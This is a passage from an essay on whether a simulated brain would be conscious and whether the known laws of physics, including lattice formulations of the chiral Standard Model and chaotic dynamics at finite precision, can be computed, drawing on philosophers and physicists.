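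He is less definite than Searle about how a simulation would behave. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation could have at least an approximation of the brain's intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system does. But he leaves open the possibility that some abilities of living things can never be adequately simulated. If so, he would be wrong to grant that the simulated woman gives the same answers, and he would need to explain which premise of the simulation argument fails.

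Seth and Tononi, with the philosopher Ned Block, argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, October 2026) that intelligence is not enough for experience. They conclude that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", no matter how intelligent it is. Fleming lists their reasons in *Unconscious by default?* (2026): intelligence and consciousness are different things, there are problems with the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, and several theories tie consciousness to a particular material.

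Fleming, a cognitive scientist, objects to the first reason because the article defines intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Researchers have learned about human consciousness by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and have linked consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. If a machine had all those functions, the definition would count them as more intelligence, so no experiment could provide evidence that the machine was conscious. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on overlooked biological details while planning and imagination don't. He adds that if researchers identified the details that matter, engineers might be able to reproduce them in silicon.

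*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, traces disagreements like this one to different views about the level at which a system would have to resemble a conscious being to be conscious itself. The table lists the paper's five levels, and the last column applies them to the simulated woman, assuming she runs on an ordinary computer.

| Level | What has to match | Does she match? |
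|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the system does | Yes |
| Computational | The information processing that produces the behaviour | Yes, if the simulation is detailed enough |
| Causal structure | How the physical parts affect one another | Probably not, according to Tononi and Koch |
| Organism | How a living body maintains itself | No, only her simulated cells do this |
| Organism and environment | How a living body interacts with its surroundings | No, unless she counts as having a living body |

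### Carroll's zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one but has no experiences. It cries after a breakup and insists that it has an inner life. Philosophers usually use zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. They reason that if we can imagine all the same physical events happening without experience, then experience must be something more than physical events.

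Carroll reverses the argument by imagining two worlds. P-world contains only physical things, which obey the Core Theory. Ψ-world (pronounced "psi-world") is made of consciousness at the deepest level, but every electron in it does exactly what its counterpart does in P-world.

Suppose a woman in each world burns her hand and says, "I have an inner experience that physics leaves out." In P-world, the particles in her brain and body completely explain why she says it. The particles in Ψ-world move in the same way for the same reasons, so they completely explain her words there too. She would have said the same thing without the extra consciousness, so Carroll concludes that her words are no evidence for it.

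She might answer that her evidence is the pain itself, not what she says about it. But her memory of the pain and her conviction that physics can't explain it also affect what she later writes and does. If the memory and the conviction are brain states, they too have the same causes in both worlds.

Philip Goff has suggested that consciousness still does something in Ψ-world, since that world is made of it. Carroll compares this to two tables that are identical except that one is wood and the other iron, each with a coffee cup on it. The iron does hold up its cup, but wood would hold it up just as well, so to explain why the cup doesn't fall, we need to know only that there is a solid table under it.

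This is a good argument against theories that add mental properties to a brain without changing its physics. It isn't a direct argument against Searle, Tononi or Seth, because a simulated woman is not a zombie in this sense. She runs on transistors, and all three think this physical difference is why she has no mind. They can hold that the real woman's pain is a physical process that makes her cry out, and that a different physical process produces the same cry in the simulation.

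The coffee cup example is still a difficulty for them. If a simulation can give every report a person gives, then living tissue and a high Φ are unnecessary for those reports, just as iron is unnecessary for holding up a cup. A defender of position B can reply that you can't learn whether a table is made of iron by seeing that it holds up a cup. That is true, so a report of pain can't show by itself whether the speaker has what the theory requires.

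### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has a well-known argument that a change of material would not remove consciousness. In the version described in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices until the whole brain is silicon. Each device responds to every input exactly as the original neuron would have, so the person behaves as before throughout.

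Replacing a single neuron seems unlikely to change a person's experience. If consciousness is gone once every neuron has been replaced, it must either vanish at some particular neuron or fade gradually. Suppose it fades, and the person burns her hand when half her neurons have been replaced. She says that it hurts as much as ever, because her behaviour hasn't changed, but she feels only a faint ache. She would be badly wrong about her own pain but still sensible about everything else. It is easier to believe that the pain stays the same.

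Block says the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material will change it, whatever the person says. She also doesn't have to notice the change. To notice that a pain is fading, she must compare it with her memory of how it was, and people can miss gradual changes in what they experience. This shows that the fading is possible, but it is still odd that she could never notice it, even if she paid close attention and reasoned correctly.

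Other critics deny that the surgeons could carry out the first step. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that neurons evolved so that their functions depend closely on their chemistry, and that nothing made of silicon is likely to be able to take over. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes instead of staying at the synapses, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth also cites a finding by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons seem to fire to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up. A silicon device that fired for the same reason would need its own metabolism. Seth concludes that only another neuron could perfectly replace a neuron.

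These are serious objections to Chalmers's argument, which depends on devices that match the neurons in every situation, but they are less of a problem for a brain simulation. A silicon neuron inside a living brain has to absorb and release real nitric oxide, because the living cells around it respond to the gas. When the whole brain is simulated, the computer can calculate how much of the gas there would be at each point and how the simulated neurons would respond. It can calculate the effects of metabolism too. This might take an impractical amount of computing, but the computer wouldn't need a metabolism.

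Cao's objection is also awkward for position B. If only living tissue could produce the right behaviour, the simulated woman would not behave like the real one, but position B assumes that she would. Someone who holds position B has to accept that a calculation can reproduce the chemistry's effect on behaviour, and then argue that it can't reproduce the effect on consciousness.

### Whether consciousness makes a physical difference

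Carroll's dilemma also applies to simulations. If consciousness changes physical events in the brain, a simulation that leaves out those changes should eventually behave differently from the person. If consciousness has no effect on those events, the person's reports of experience are not evidence that the person is conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, develop the first possibility into an argument about computer chips. They call something "dynamically relevant" if a theory that omits it would wrongly predict how a system changes over time. A heavy box in the boot of a car is relevant to how the car takes a corner, unlike the colour of the seats. They argue that consciousness is plausibly relevant too. In a typical experiment, a volunteer presses a button to show whether she consciously saw a picture. If her consciousness made no difference to which button she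 pressed or to her brain activity, researchers could learn nothing about it from the experiment.

Their argument, in simplified form, is this:

1. Manufacturers design and test chips so that they do exactly what a computational specification prescribes, and so that any deviation is prevented or corrected.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant, a conscious AI system would deviate from that specification.
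3. AI systems run on such chips.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

In an earlier version of the paper, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) answer several objections. They admit that testing is imperfect and that chips sometimes make errors, but argue that these errors are mostly random, whereas consciousness should have systematic effects. A chip that made random draws would leave slightly more room for consciousness to have an effect, since it could influence which outcome occurred, though not the odds. They think a quantum computer might leave enough room if consciousness is related to wave function collapse.

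If consciousness changed how neurons behave according to a computable law, a simulation that included that law would behave like the brain. Its chips would still follow their specification at every step, so by Kleiner and Ludwig's reasoning it would not be conscious. Searle's conclusion would then be correct, but only because consciousness made neurons depart from the known laws of physics, and there is no evidence that it does.

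The car example shows a weak point in the argument. The box makes the car behave differently from what a theory of empty cars predicts, but the car still obeys the laws of physics, and a physicist who includes the box in the calculation will get the right answer. The woman's pain might be like the box. A theory of her brain that left out the processes involved in pain would fail to predict that she cries out, but the Core Theory, applied to all her particles, would give the right probability that she does.

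The 2023 proof assumes that if consciousness makes a difference relative to a higher-level theory, such as one in neuroscience, it also makes a difference relative to quantum theory. The box example shows that this does not follow. Without that assumption, the argument rules out only a consciousness that would make chips depart from their specification or from known physics. Someone who thinks consciousness is a type of computation can say it affects what a computer does the way any program does, with every transistor working as designed. Kleiner and Ludwig do not claim to have shown that consciousness is dynamically relevant, and offer the theorem as a reason to investigate whether it is.

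So the dilemma can be avoided if pain is a physical process in the brain. Pain can then make the woman cry out without changing any physical law, and a simulation that includes all the physics will include pain's effects. Her reports are evidence of pain just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of heat. A computer that simulates the thermometer will display the same number, but that isn't evidence that the computer is at that temperature. Searle and Seth can likewise say that the simulated woman's reports aren't evidence that the computer feels pain. IIT has more difficulty here, because its equations calculate a system's experience from its physical description without giving that experience any effect on what the system does. Kleiner and Ludwig think IIT's mathematics needs revision for this reason.

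One problem with the comparison to a thermometer is that a simulation of Searle's brain would write the same arguments that simulations understand nothing, and would be just as sure that it understood them. Searle couldn't point to any step in his own reasoning that the simulation's lacked. To show that he is right about himself and the simulation is wrong about itself, he would need independent evidence about which physical processes produce a mind. The experiments on sleep and anaesthesia don't yet provide it, because they change the brain's physical processes and its computation together.

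## Whether the known laws of physics can be computed

Searle grants that a computer could reproduce everything the woman with the burned hand says. His concession depends on premise 3, that a computer can calculate what the laws of physics imply for her brain. Carroll's evidence shows that physicists know those laws, but a known law could still have consequences that no procedure can calculate. Several results in mathematics and physics look like examples of this, and until October 2026 nobody knew how to simulate the whole Standard Model on a computer, even in principle.

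### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, argued that the Church–Turing thesis rests on an implicit claim about physics. The claim is that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. This is a strict form of the physical Church–Turing thesis. According to *Deutsch’s computer*, he considered it stronger than the original thesis, which is about what a clerk can compute with pencil and paper.

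A Turing machine fails Deutsch's test in a world of classical physics. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, but a Turing machine has only countably many separate configurations, so almost all of the angles have no exact counterpart in the machine. Deutsch therefore designed a quantum computer. Its tape is a row of qubits, quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. Like an electron's spin, a qubit has a continuously varying amplitude for each state. A row of qubits can match a row of spins exactly, and measuring the qubits gives each result with the right probability.

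Deutsch needed a quantum computer because he required a perfect simulation, whereas premise 3 requires only a simulation to any chosen precision. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* (2024), Aaronson described the physical Church–Turing thesis in this weaker form, as the claim that, given enough information about how a process starts, a Turing machine can simulate it "to any desired accuracy (at least probabilistically)". For example, an ordinary computer can easily calculate a pendulum's angle to a hundred decimal places.

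### Slow and impossible

An ordinary computer can simulate quantum systems too. Two electron spins have four amplitudes, for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down, and *n* spins have 2ⁿ. A program can store them all in a list, ψ, and repeatedly apply a discrete version of the Schrödinger equation:

ψ(t + δ) ≈ ψ(t) − (i/ħ) H ψ(t) δ.

Here δ is a very short time and H is a table of numbers that represents the energy. A smaller δ gives a smaller error, and a mathematician can work out in advance how small δ must be for a given accuracy. At the end, the program squares the sizes of the amplitudes to get probabilities and uses them to draw an outcome at random.

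The list of amplitudes quickly becomes too long for a classical computer to store as the number of spins grows. Ten spins require 1,024 amplitudes, fifty require about 10¹⁵, and three hundred require about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could represent the same three hundred spins with three hundred qubits. Aaronson writes that a classical computer can do any simulation that a quantum computer can, "albeit possibly exponentially slower".

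For the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, this method is hopelessly slow in practice, but that doesn't make the problem non-computable. The program finishes after a number of steps that someone could write down beforehand, and a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. In contrast, no program can solve the halting problem. Refuting premise 3 would require a physical process that no program can compute, however long it runs.

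### A wave that no computer can follow

The best-known candidate comes from the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who studied the standard wave equation in three dimensions in the early 1980s. They found a wave whose height is computable everywhere at time 0 but not computable at time 1, according to the summary in *non-computable waves* (Weihrauch 2000).

The wave works by focusing. Suppose it starts at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a central point. Whatever starts on a sphere of radius t reaches the centre at time t, if the wave's speed is 1. The height there is then

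u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. So the height at the centre at time 1 depends on how steep the starting wave was at r = 1. This matters because a function can be computable when its slope is not. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, give the calculation of slopes as an important example of a practical problem that no Turing machine can solve in general.

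To see how this can happen, imagine a program that runs every Turing machine side by side, each on a blank tape, and lists the ones that halt. Let a(n) be the number of the nth machine on the list. Near r = 1, let the starting wave be

f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(n)) · 2^(−n) · sin(2ⁿ(r − 1)).

Each term is a ripple. The nth ripple is less than 2^(−n) high, so a computer needs only the first few to calculate f to a given precision. But at r = 1 the nth ripple has a slope of 2^(−a(n)), and a machine with a low number may take a very long time to halt, so a steep ripple can appear arbitrarily late in the list. The total slope at r = 1 is the sum of 2^(−a) over every machine *a* that halts. In binary, digit *a* of this sum is 1 if machine *a* halts and 0 otherwise, so a computer that could calculate the sum would solve the halting problem. Since f(1) is zero, the sum is also the height of the wave at the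 centre at time 1.

The mathematics is correct, but no real wave could have this shape, because the ripples get shorter without end. If the sphere has a radius of one metre, the thirty-sixth ripple has a wavelength smaller than an atom, and sound in brain tissue can't have a wavelength shorter than the distance between molecules. A wave that stops after any finite number of ripples has a computable height at every later time.

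The computer scientists Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong also objected to the notion of computability behind the result. *Computable physics*, an entry in the online reference work nLab, explains their view that physics needs what logicians call type-II computability. A type-II machine receives increasingly accurate approximations of the starting state, as a physicist might get from better instruments, and has to return increasingly accurate approximations of the later state. The answer then depends on what counts as a good approximation. Two waves can have almost the same height everywhere but very different slopes, and the slopes determine what happens at the centre. Slopes also contribute to a wave's energy, so any sensible physical description of how it starts should include them. In such a description, the non-computable number is already there at time 0, and the wave only carries it to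 the centre.

For neurons, the wave equation matters less than the Schrödinger equation, whose evolution is also type-II computable, according to proofs by Weihrauch and Zhong listed on nLab. As two quantum states evolve under the Schrödinger equation, the total size of the differences between their amplitudes stays exactly the same. An error in the starting amplitudes therefore doesn't grow, and nothing like the ripples can build up.

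### The spectral gap

A second candidate involves the spectral gap of a material, which is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. For larger and larger pieces of the material, the gap may stay above some fixed value or shrink towards zero, and this affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)*, proved that no algorithm can tell, for every possible material, which happens. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result to chains of particles.

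For any Turing machine, the proof shows how to design forces between neighbouring particles in a material so that their lowest-energy arrangement encodes the machine's whole run. Whether the material has a gap then depends on whether the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a material has a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

The result is about infinitely large materials. A finite piece has a finite table of energies, and a computer can calculate its gap by the slow methods above. But the computer can't determine from this what will happen at every larger size, because a gap that has held steady for a billion sizes may close at the next one. This limit doesn't apply to a brain, which has a single, finite size. A simulation also doesn't need the brain's spectral gap, since it only has to calculate the next state from the present one.

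Aaronson accepts that simulating physics could conceivably have turned out to be undecidable, as problems about tiles and whole-number equations did, even though they aren't stated in terms of halting. But he thinks that laws that allowed this would look radically different from the ones physicists believe in. He sets aside proofs that rely on unlimited energy or infinite precision, and Pour-El and Richards's wave needs infinite precision.

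### The claim that undecidability rules out simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, that the universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a finished theory of quantum gravity as a formal system in which space and time would follow from a finite set of axioms. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem some true statements cannot be proved in it. They take these to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, and say that only "non-algorithmic understanding" can reach such facts. They conclude that no simulation could be the universe, because a simulation is an algorithm.

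They use the mathematics loosely in places. For example, a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's limits only what a system can prove about how complex particular things are, but they say it makes every sufficiently complex sentence undecidable. The sentence "n = n" is complex when n is a huge number with no short description, yet it is still easy to prove.

As Redden (2025) points out in *Provability vs. Execution*, the main mistake is to confuse proving things about a process with carrying it out. In Conway's Game of Life, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A cheap computer can still run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require answering that question. Redden concludes that undecidability would block a simulation only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that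 it does.

The same goes for a brain. It may be impossible to prove whether a simulated man who never ages, in a simulated room that never changes, will ever say a particular word. But running the simulation for one minute of simulated time would show whether he says it in that minute.

*Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, a clarification by Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026), distinguishes their argument from Penrose's. A standard reply to Penrose is that people may reason inconsistently, but Faizal and colleagues say that reality can't be inconsistent. They conclude that either a complete theory must include non-algorithmic truths or reality contradicts itself. They don't address the possibility Redden described, that the rule for what happens next is consistent and computable even though some questions about it can't be settled by proof.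 In *the meta theory of everything and the retreat into mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026), a critic says that appealing to non-algorithmic understanding is closer to "theology or poetry" than to physics. Even if Faizal and colleagues were right about quantum gravity, that wouldn't by itself refute premise 3, because their examples come from black holes and the smallest scales of space, and premise 3 is about the Core Theory.

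### Left-handed and right-handed particles

The most serious difficulty for premise 3 came from the Core Theory. A quantum field has a value at every point of space, and no computer can store infinitely many values. Physicists usually replace space and time with a lattice, a grid of points a distance *a* apart, and repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller *a*. This works very well for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, which holds quarks together. It fails for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

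The reason is that the weak force distinguishes left from right. Electrons, quarks and other matter particles are fermions. A massless fermion is right-handed if its spin points in its direction of travel and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. In 1956 Chien-Shiung Wu showed that the weak force acts preferentially on left-handed particles (and on right-handed antiparticles). Physicists call a theory with this asymmetry *chiral*. Putting such a theory on a simple lattice removes the asymmetry.

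One dimension of space is enough to show how. There, the counterpart of a right-handed particle is one that only moves right. In suitable units, its energy equals its momentum, E = p. On a lattice, the program has to replace the slope of a wave with the difference between its values at neighbouring points, which changes the formula to

E = sin(pa)/a.

For small p this is almost the same as E = p. But a wave that exists only at points a distance *a* apart is unchanged if its momentum increases by 2π/a, so the possible momenta form a circle. Around this circle, E rises through zero at p = 0 and falls through zero at p = π/a. A particle whose energy falls as its momentum rises moves left. The lattice has therefore added an unwanted left-moving partner, which is as easy to produce as the original because its energy is close to zero. A finer lattice makes π/a larger but doesn't remove the partner,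 because E still falls through zero there.

A different formula doesn't help either, because any continuous curve on a circle that goes up through zero must also come down through it. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved more generally in 1981 that, under mild assumptions, a lattice that treats all its points alike produces left-handed and right-handed fermions in matching pairs. Physicists call this the fermion doubling problem.

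Kenneth Wilson removed the extra particles from QCD, the theory of the strong force, by adding a term proportional to (1 − cos pa)/a. This is zero at p = 0 but 2/a at p = π/a, so the unwanted partner becomes too heavy to matter. Like a mass, the added term turns left-handed particles into right-handed ones and back. This is harmless for the strong force, which treats both alike. But left-handed and right-handed particles have different weak charges, so Wilson's term would let weak charge appear and disappear, violating gauge invariance, the symmetry on which the theory of the weak force depends.

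The physicist David Tong used the doubling problem in a lecture to argue that we do not live in a computer simulation. If nobody can put the Standard Model on a lattice, he suggested, nobody can be running our universe on a computer. Aaronson points out that Tong admits soon afterwards that this is "clickbait", an excuse to explain the problem. Physicists had known ways round the doubling problem for decades, though they had no proof that these always worked. One is to add a dimension of space, so that left-handed particles sit on one boundary and right-handed ones on another, and then move the boundaries far apart. Tong had helped to develop such methods.

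Aaronson also separates three questions that Tong conflates: whether present methods can simulate known physics, whether the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, and whether our universe is a simulation inside a larger one. Only the second matters for premise 3, and even a theorem that excluded every possible lattice wouldn't answer it, because other methods of calculation would remain. This reply is right, but premise 3 still had a problem in 2024. Nobody had a complete mathematical definition of the Standard Model, and it is hard to say that a theory is computable before someone has defined it exactly.

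### Three constructions in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a definition on a lattice in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026). He started from overlap fermions, an earlier invention that avoids the doubling theorem by slightly changing what "left-handed" means on a lattice. With this change, however, the set of left-handed states depends on the gauge field, the field that carries the forces. To calculate anything, physicists must add up the contributions of all these states, and for each gauge field the rule for adding them leaves an angle, or phase, undetermined. They must choose all the phases so that they vary smoothly from one gauge field to the next and respect gauge invariance. Martin Lüscher had managed this for simpler forces like electromagnetism, but not for the weak force.

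Craig builds a smooth gauge field from the lattice values and samples it on finer and finer lattices. The phase changes a little at each refinement, and the sum of these changes gives the phase on the original lattice. The sum converges for the Standard Model because the charges of its particles make certain quantum effects, called anomalies, cancel exactly. For most imaginable sets of particles, it would not converge. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra led the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Craig says the result is "of principle, rather than practice".

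In *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026), the physicist Stephen Hsu puts only the gauge and Higgs fields on a lattice and leaves the quarks and leptons in continuous space, so there are no lattice fermions to double. He also includes the interactions with the Higgs field that give quarks and charged leptons their masses. For a fixed lattice spacing and a finite volume, his construction gives finite results that respect gauge invariance.

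Edward Witten arrived at a similar scheme independently and asked whether a computer could run it. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, multiplies the contribution of each gauge field by a factor from the fermions:

|det D| × exp(−iπη).

Here D is the operator that describes fermions moving through that gauge field, and |det D| is roughly the size of the product of its eigenvalues. The angle η comes from a related operator in five dimensions and roughly counts how many more of its eigenvalues are positive than negative. Putting either operator directly on a lattice could bring the doubling problem back, so Witten works with squares. To find |det D|, the computer uses D multiplied by its mirror-image operator, which can be put on a lattice without difficulty. To find η, it computes the eigenvalues λ of the square of the five-dimensional operator.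 For each λ, the operator itself has an eigenvalue of either +√λ or −√λ, and a simple check shows which.

A finite lattice has finitely many links between its points, and each link variable has a bounded range. A computer that can calculate the fermion factor for any gauge field can therefore calculate the whole sum over gauge fields. Witten concludes that a computer could carry out the scheme in principle, "but not in practice by Monte Carlo methods".

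Monte Carlo methods estimate a sum from a random sample, in which each gauge field is drawn with a probability proportional to its contribution. Here the exponential factor gives the contributions different complex phases, so they can't serve as probabilities, and they largely cancel. If their average is a millionth the size of a typical contribution, a program would need more than a trillion samples just to distinguish it from zero, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Larger lattices make the cancellation worse. As with the three hundred spins, the calculation is not impossible, but known methods are too slow.

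### The continuum and real time

All three constructions work at a fixed lattice spacing. Nobody has proved that their results for the Standard Model approach a definite limit as the spacing shrinks to zero, and Craig and Hsu both list this as an open problem.

A further difficulty is that all three constructions treat time as a fourth dimension of space. This standard technique turns oscillating sums into better-behaved ones and works well for calculating masses and other fixed properties, but a brain simulation has to follow events as they happen. A commenter called Moshe on Aaronson's post remarks that no single run of a lattice calculation looks like anything in nature, and that physicists extract the answer afterwards by a sophisticated analysis of many runs. To recover ordinary time and probabilities that are never negative, physicists need the lattice theory to have a property called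 reflection positivity. Hsu proves this property for a modified version of his construction without the Higgs interactions, but whether it holds with them is still an open question.

Other physicists are working in ordinary time from the start, though so far in one dimension of space. In *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*, Lootens and Singh (2026) simulated a model with two left-moving particles, of charges 3 and 4, and two right-moving particles, of charges 5 and 0. The anomalies cancel because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². The simulation used a finite number of states at each lattice point. In theory, the model contains a single massless fermion at low energies, so a quantity called the central charge should equal 1. The simulation gave 1.002 ± 0.001.

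In *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer*, Cohen, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026) used no lattice. They put a closely related model on a circle, kept only the states below a maximum energy, and calculated its energy levels on a laptop. The results agreed with the exact solution. Cohen and colleagues warn that extending the method to more dimensions and to forces like the weak force is not straightforward. Lootens and Singh say that a practical method for the Standard Model "remains elusive".

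No one has yet proved that a Turing machine can simulate, to any chosen precision, how the full Standard Model evolves over time. There is also no known reason why it couldn't, and the obstacle that looked most like one has turned out to be a solvable technical problem.

### Why brain chemistry hardly depends on this

A neuron's behavior depends on electrons, atomic nuclei and the electromagnetic forces between them. Electromagnetism treats left-handed and right-handed particles alike, so Wilson's method can handle the doubling problem. The same is true of the strong force, which holds the nuclei together. Chemical reactions leave nuclei intact, so a brain simulation could use their measured masses, charges and magnetic properties instead of calculating what happens inside them.

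The equation that remains is the Schrödinger equation with an energy of the form

H = Σ pᵢ²/2mᵢ + Σ qᵢqⱼ/(4πε₀rᵢⱼ) + small corrections.

The first sum is the energy of motion of every electron and nucleus, where pᵢ is a particle's momentum and mᵢ its mass. The second is the electrical energy of every pair, where the q's are their charges, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them and ε₀ is a constant. The corrections cover magnetism, relativity and the emission and absorption of light. Gravity adds a steady downward pull. Quantum chemists routinely solve equations of this form for small molecules using step-by-step arithmetic. A Turing machine could do the same arithmetic for a large system, given enough time.

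The weak force acts in the brain in two ways. It makes radioactive potassium atoms decay, roughly a hundred times a second in a brain. A program can simulate these decays without a theory of the weak force by drawing them at random at the measured rate. The weak force also gives left-handed and right-handed versions of the same molecule slightly different energies. For molecules made of light atoms, such as amino acids, chemists calculate a difference of less than 10⁻¹⁵ eV. The random motion of molecules at body temperature involves more than ten trillion times as much energy. If a program left the difference out, no one could tell from what the simulated woman said. The program could also include the difference by adding a small measured or calculated term to H.

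The missing continuum limit also matters less for brains. The limit concerns what the theory implies at infinitely short distances, and the Core Theory is an effective field theory, which is not meant to apply there. A lattice fine enough for energies of 10¹¹ eV has a spacing of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a proton. The chemistry of a neuron hardly depends on what happens at such distances.

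Premise 3 refers to the known laws as a whole, and for the whole Standard Model it is a well-supported conjecture. So is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which covers black holes and whatever law replaces general relativity inside them. But a simulation of a brain needs only the part of physics that moves electrons and nuclei at body temperature, and there is good reason to think premise 3 is true for that part. Penrose's non-computable law of collapse would change this, but it isn't one of the known laws.

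## How exact a simulation would have to be

A computer that can calculate the laws of physics still has to start from numbers with a limited number of digits. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found out how much this can matter. *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) describes how he reran part of a weather simulation using numbers from a printout, which were rounded to three decimal places, while the computer had stored six. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two had nothing in common.

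Lorenz's program was chaotic, which means that small errors in it grew by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If an error doubles every T seconds, a starting error of ε becomes

ε × 2^(t/T)

after t seconds. An extra binary digit of accuracy halves ε, so it keeps the simulation on track for only T seconds longer.

Brains may well be chaotic too. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report on what it would take to copy brains into software, points out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. A brain also undergoes disturbances that no calculation can predict, such as the random decay of its radioactive potassium atoms. If a decay made one neuron fire a moment early, chaos could amplify the effect until the person said a different word. No simulation could therefore match a brain event for event for very long. The simulation argument requires only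 that a simulation get the probabilities right, but on some chaotic problems computers get even those wrong.

### The doubling map

The simplest example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the point. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping the fraction drops the digit that crosses the point. A computer that stores eight binary digits has no ninth digit to move into the empty place on the right, so it puts a 0 there.

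| Step | Stored digits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10110101 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.01101010 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.11010100 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.10101000 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.01010000 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.10100000 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.01000000 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.10000000 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.00000000 | 0 |

Every starting number with eight binary digits reaches zero within eight steps and stays there. The true map does this only for a few special numbers. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has binary digits that go on for ever without a pattern, so each step brings up a new digit. From such a start, the map keeps moving around the interval and spends equal time in equal parts of it. The computer's arithmetic is exact, so the error comes only from cutting off the starting number after eight digits.

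In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) studied what happens when the rule multiplies by some other number. They used single-precision numbers, a standard 32-bit format with about a billion values between 0 and 1, and traced where every one of those values ends up. Because a computer has only finitely many values, each run must eventually return to one it has already had, and then it repeats the same cycle. The researchers found all the cycles and the share of starting values that lead into each. From these they calculated the averages over infinitely many simulations run for ever, and compared them with the exact answers.

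For even multipliers, including 2, the computer's answer was completely wrong. For odd whole numbers it was nearly right. Fractions gave the most misleading results, because the output looked plausible but the averages were wrong by up to 2.5% for a multiplier of 5/4, 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3. With a multiplier of 3/2, the true rule has infinitely many cycles, but the computer's version has only ten, the longest of which is 11,050 steps.

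Boghosian and colleagues argue that adding digits would not fix the problem, and they expect it to be worse in more complex systems. Coveney told Tufts Now (2019) that chaotic behaviour is "richer than any digital computer can capture". In September 2026 Highfield, a science writer who has worked with Coveney, used the result to argue against digital minds. If a computer can't simulate a rule this simple, he asks, why assume that it can reproduce what a living brain does? He is writing about consciousness, but if his argument works, it also counts against the claim that an accurate simulation would behave like the brain, because a simulation with the wrong averages would give the wrong probabilities of different behaviours.

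### Does the result apply to brains?

Extra digits do help with any finite run. To follow the true doubling map for a thousand steps and end with eight correct digits, a programmer can start with 1,008 digits, which any laptop can handle. No fixed number of digits is enough for an endless run, as Boghosian and colleagues say, but brains don't run for ever. Premise 3's definition of computability also allows the machine as much tape as it needs. So the doubling map is computable, and the study gives no reason to think that the laws governing neurons are uncomputable.

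The programmer would still need to know the starting number to 1,008 digits, and nobody could measure a brain so exactly. But the computer can get the odds right without those digits. Suppose that after each doubling it fills the empty place on the right with the result of a coin toss instead of a 0. After eight steps all the original digits have gone and the computer holds eight random digits, so all 256 possible values are equally likely, as they should be. In the true map, the digits beyond the eighth of a randomly chosen number are also like coin tosses, and they move into the first eight places one at a time. Someone who could see only the first eight digits therefore could not tell the true map from the computer's version, however long they watched.

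How a program uses randomness matters, though. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, tried stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random whenever a result falls between two values it can store. This had no effect on the doubling map, where every result is exact and needs no rounding. For a multiplier of about 1.618, the golden ratio, it made the final error about 165 times smaller with 24 binary digits, but with 11 digits it made the error 2.4 times larger than ordinary rounding did. With so few digits, runs hit zero fairly often, and stochastic rounding can't get them out because zero times anything is exactly zero.

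The doubling map collapses to zero on a computer because the machine has finite precision and the rule includes no noise. A brain does have noise, because the random motion of its molecules constantly jostles its neurons. To imitate that, a program should add a small random amount at every step. If the doubling map lands on zero, a nudge of one ten-millionth is enough to free it, and after about 23 more doublings its values range over the whole interval again.

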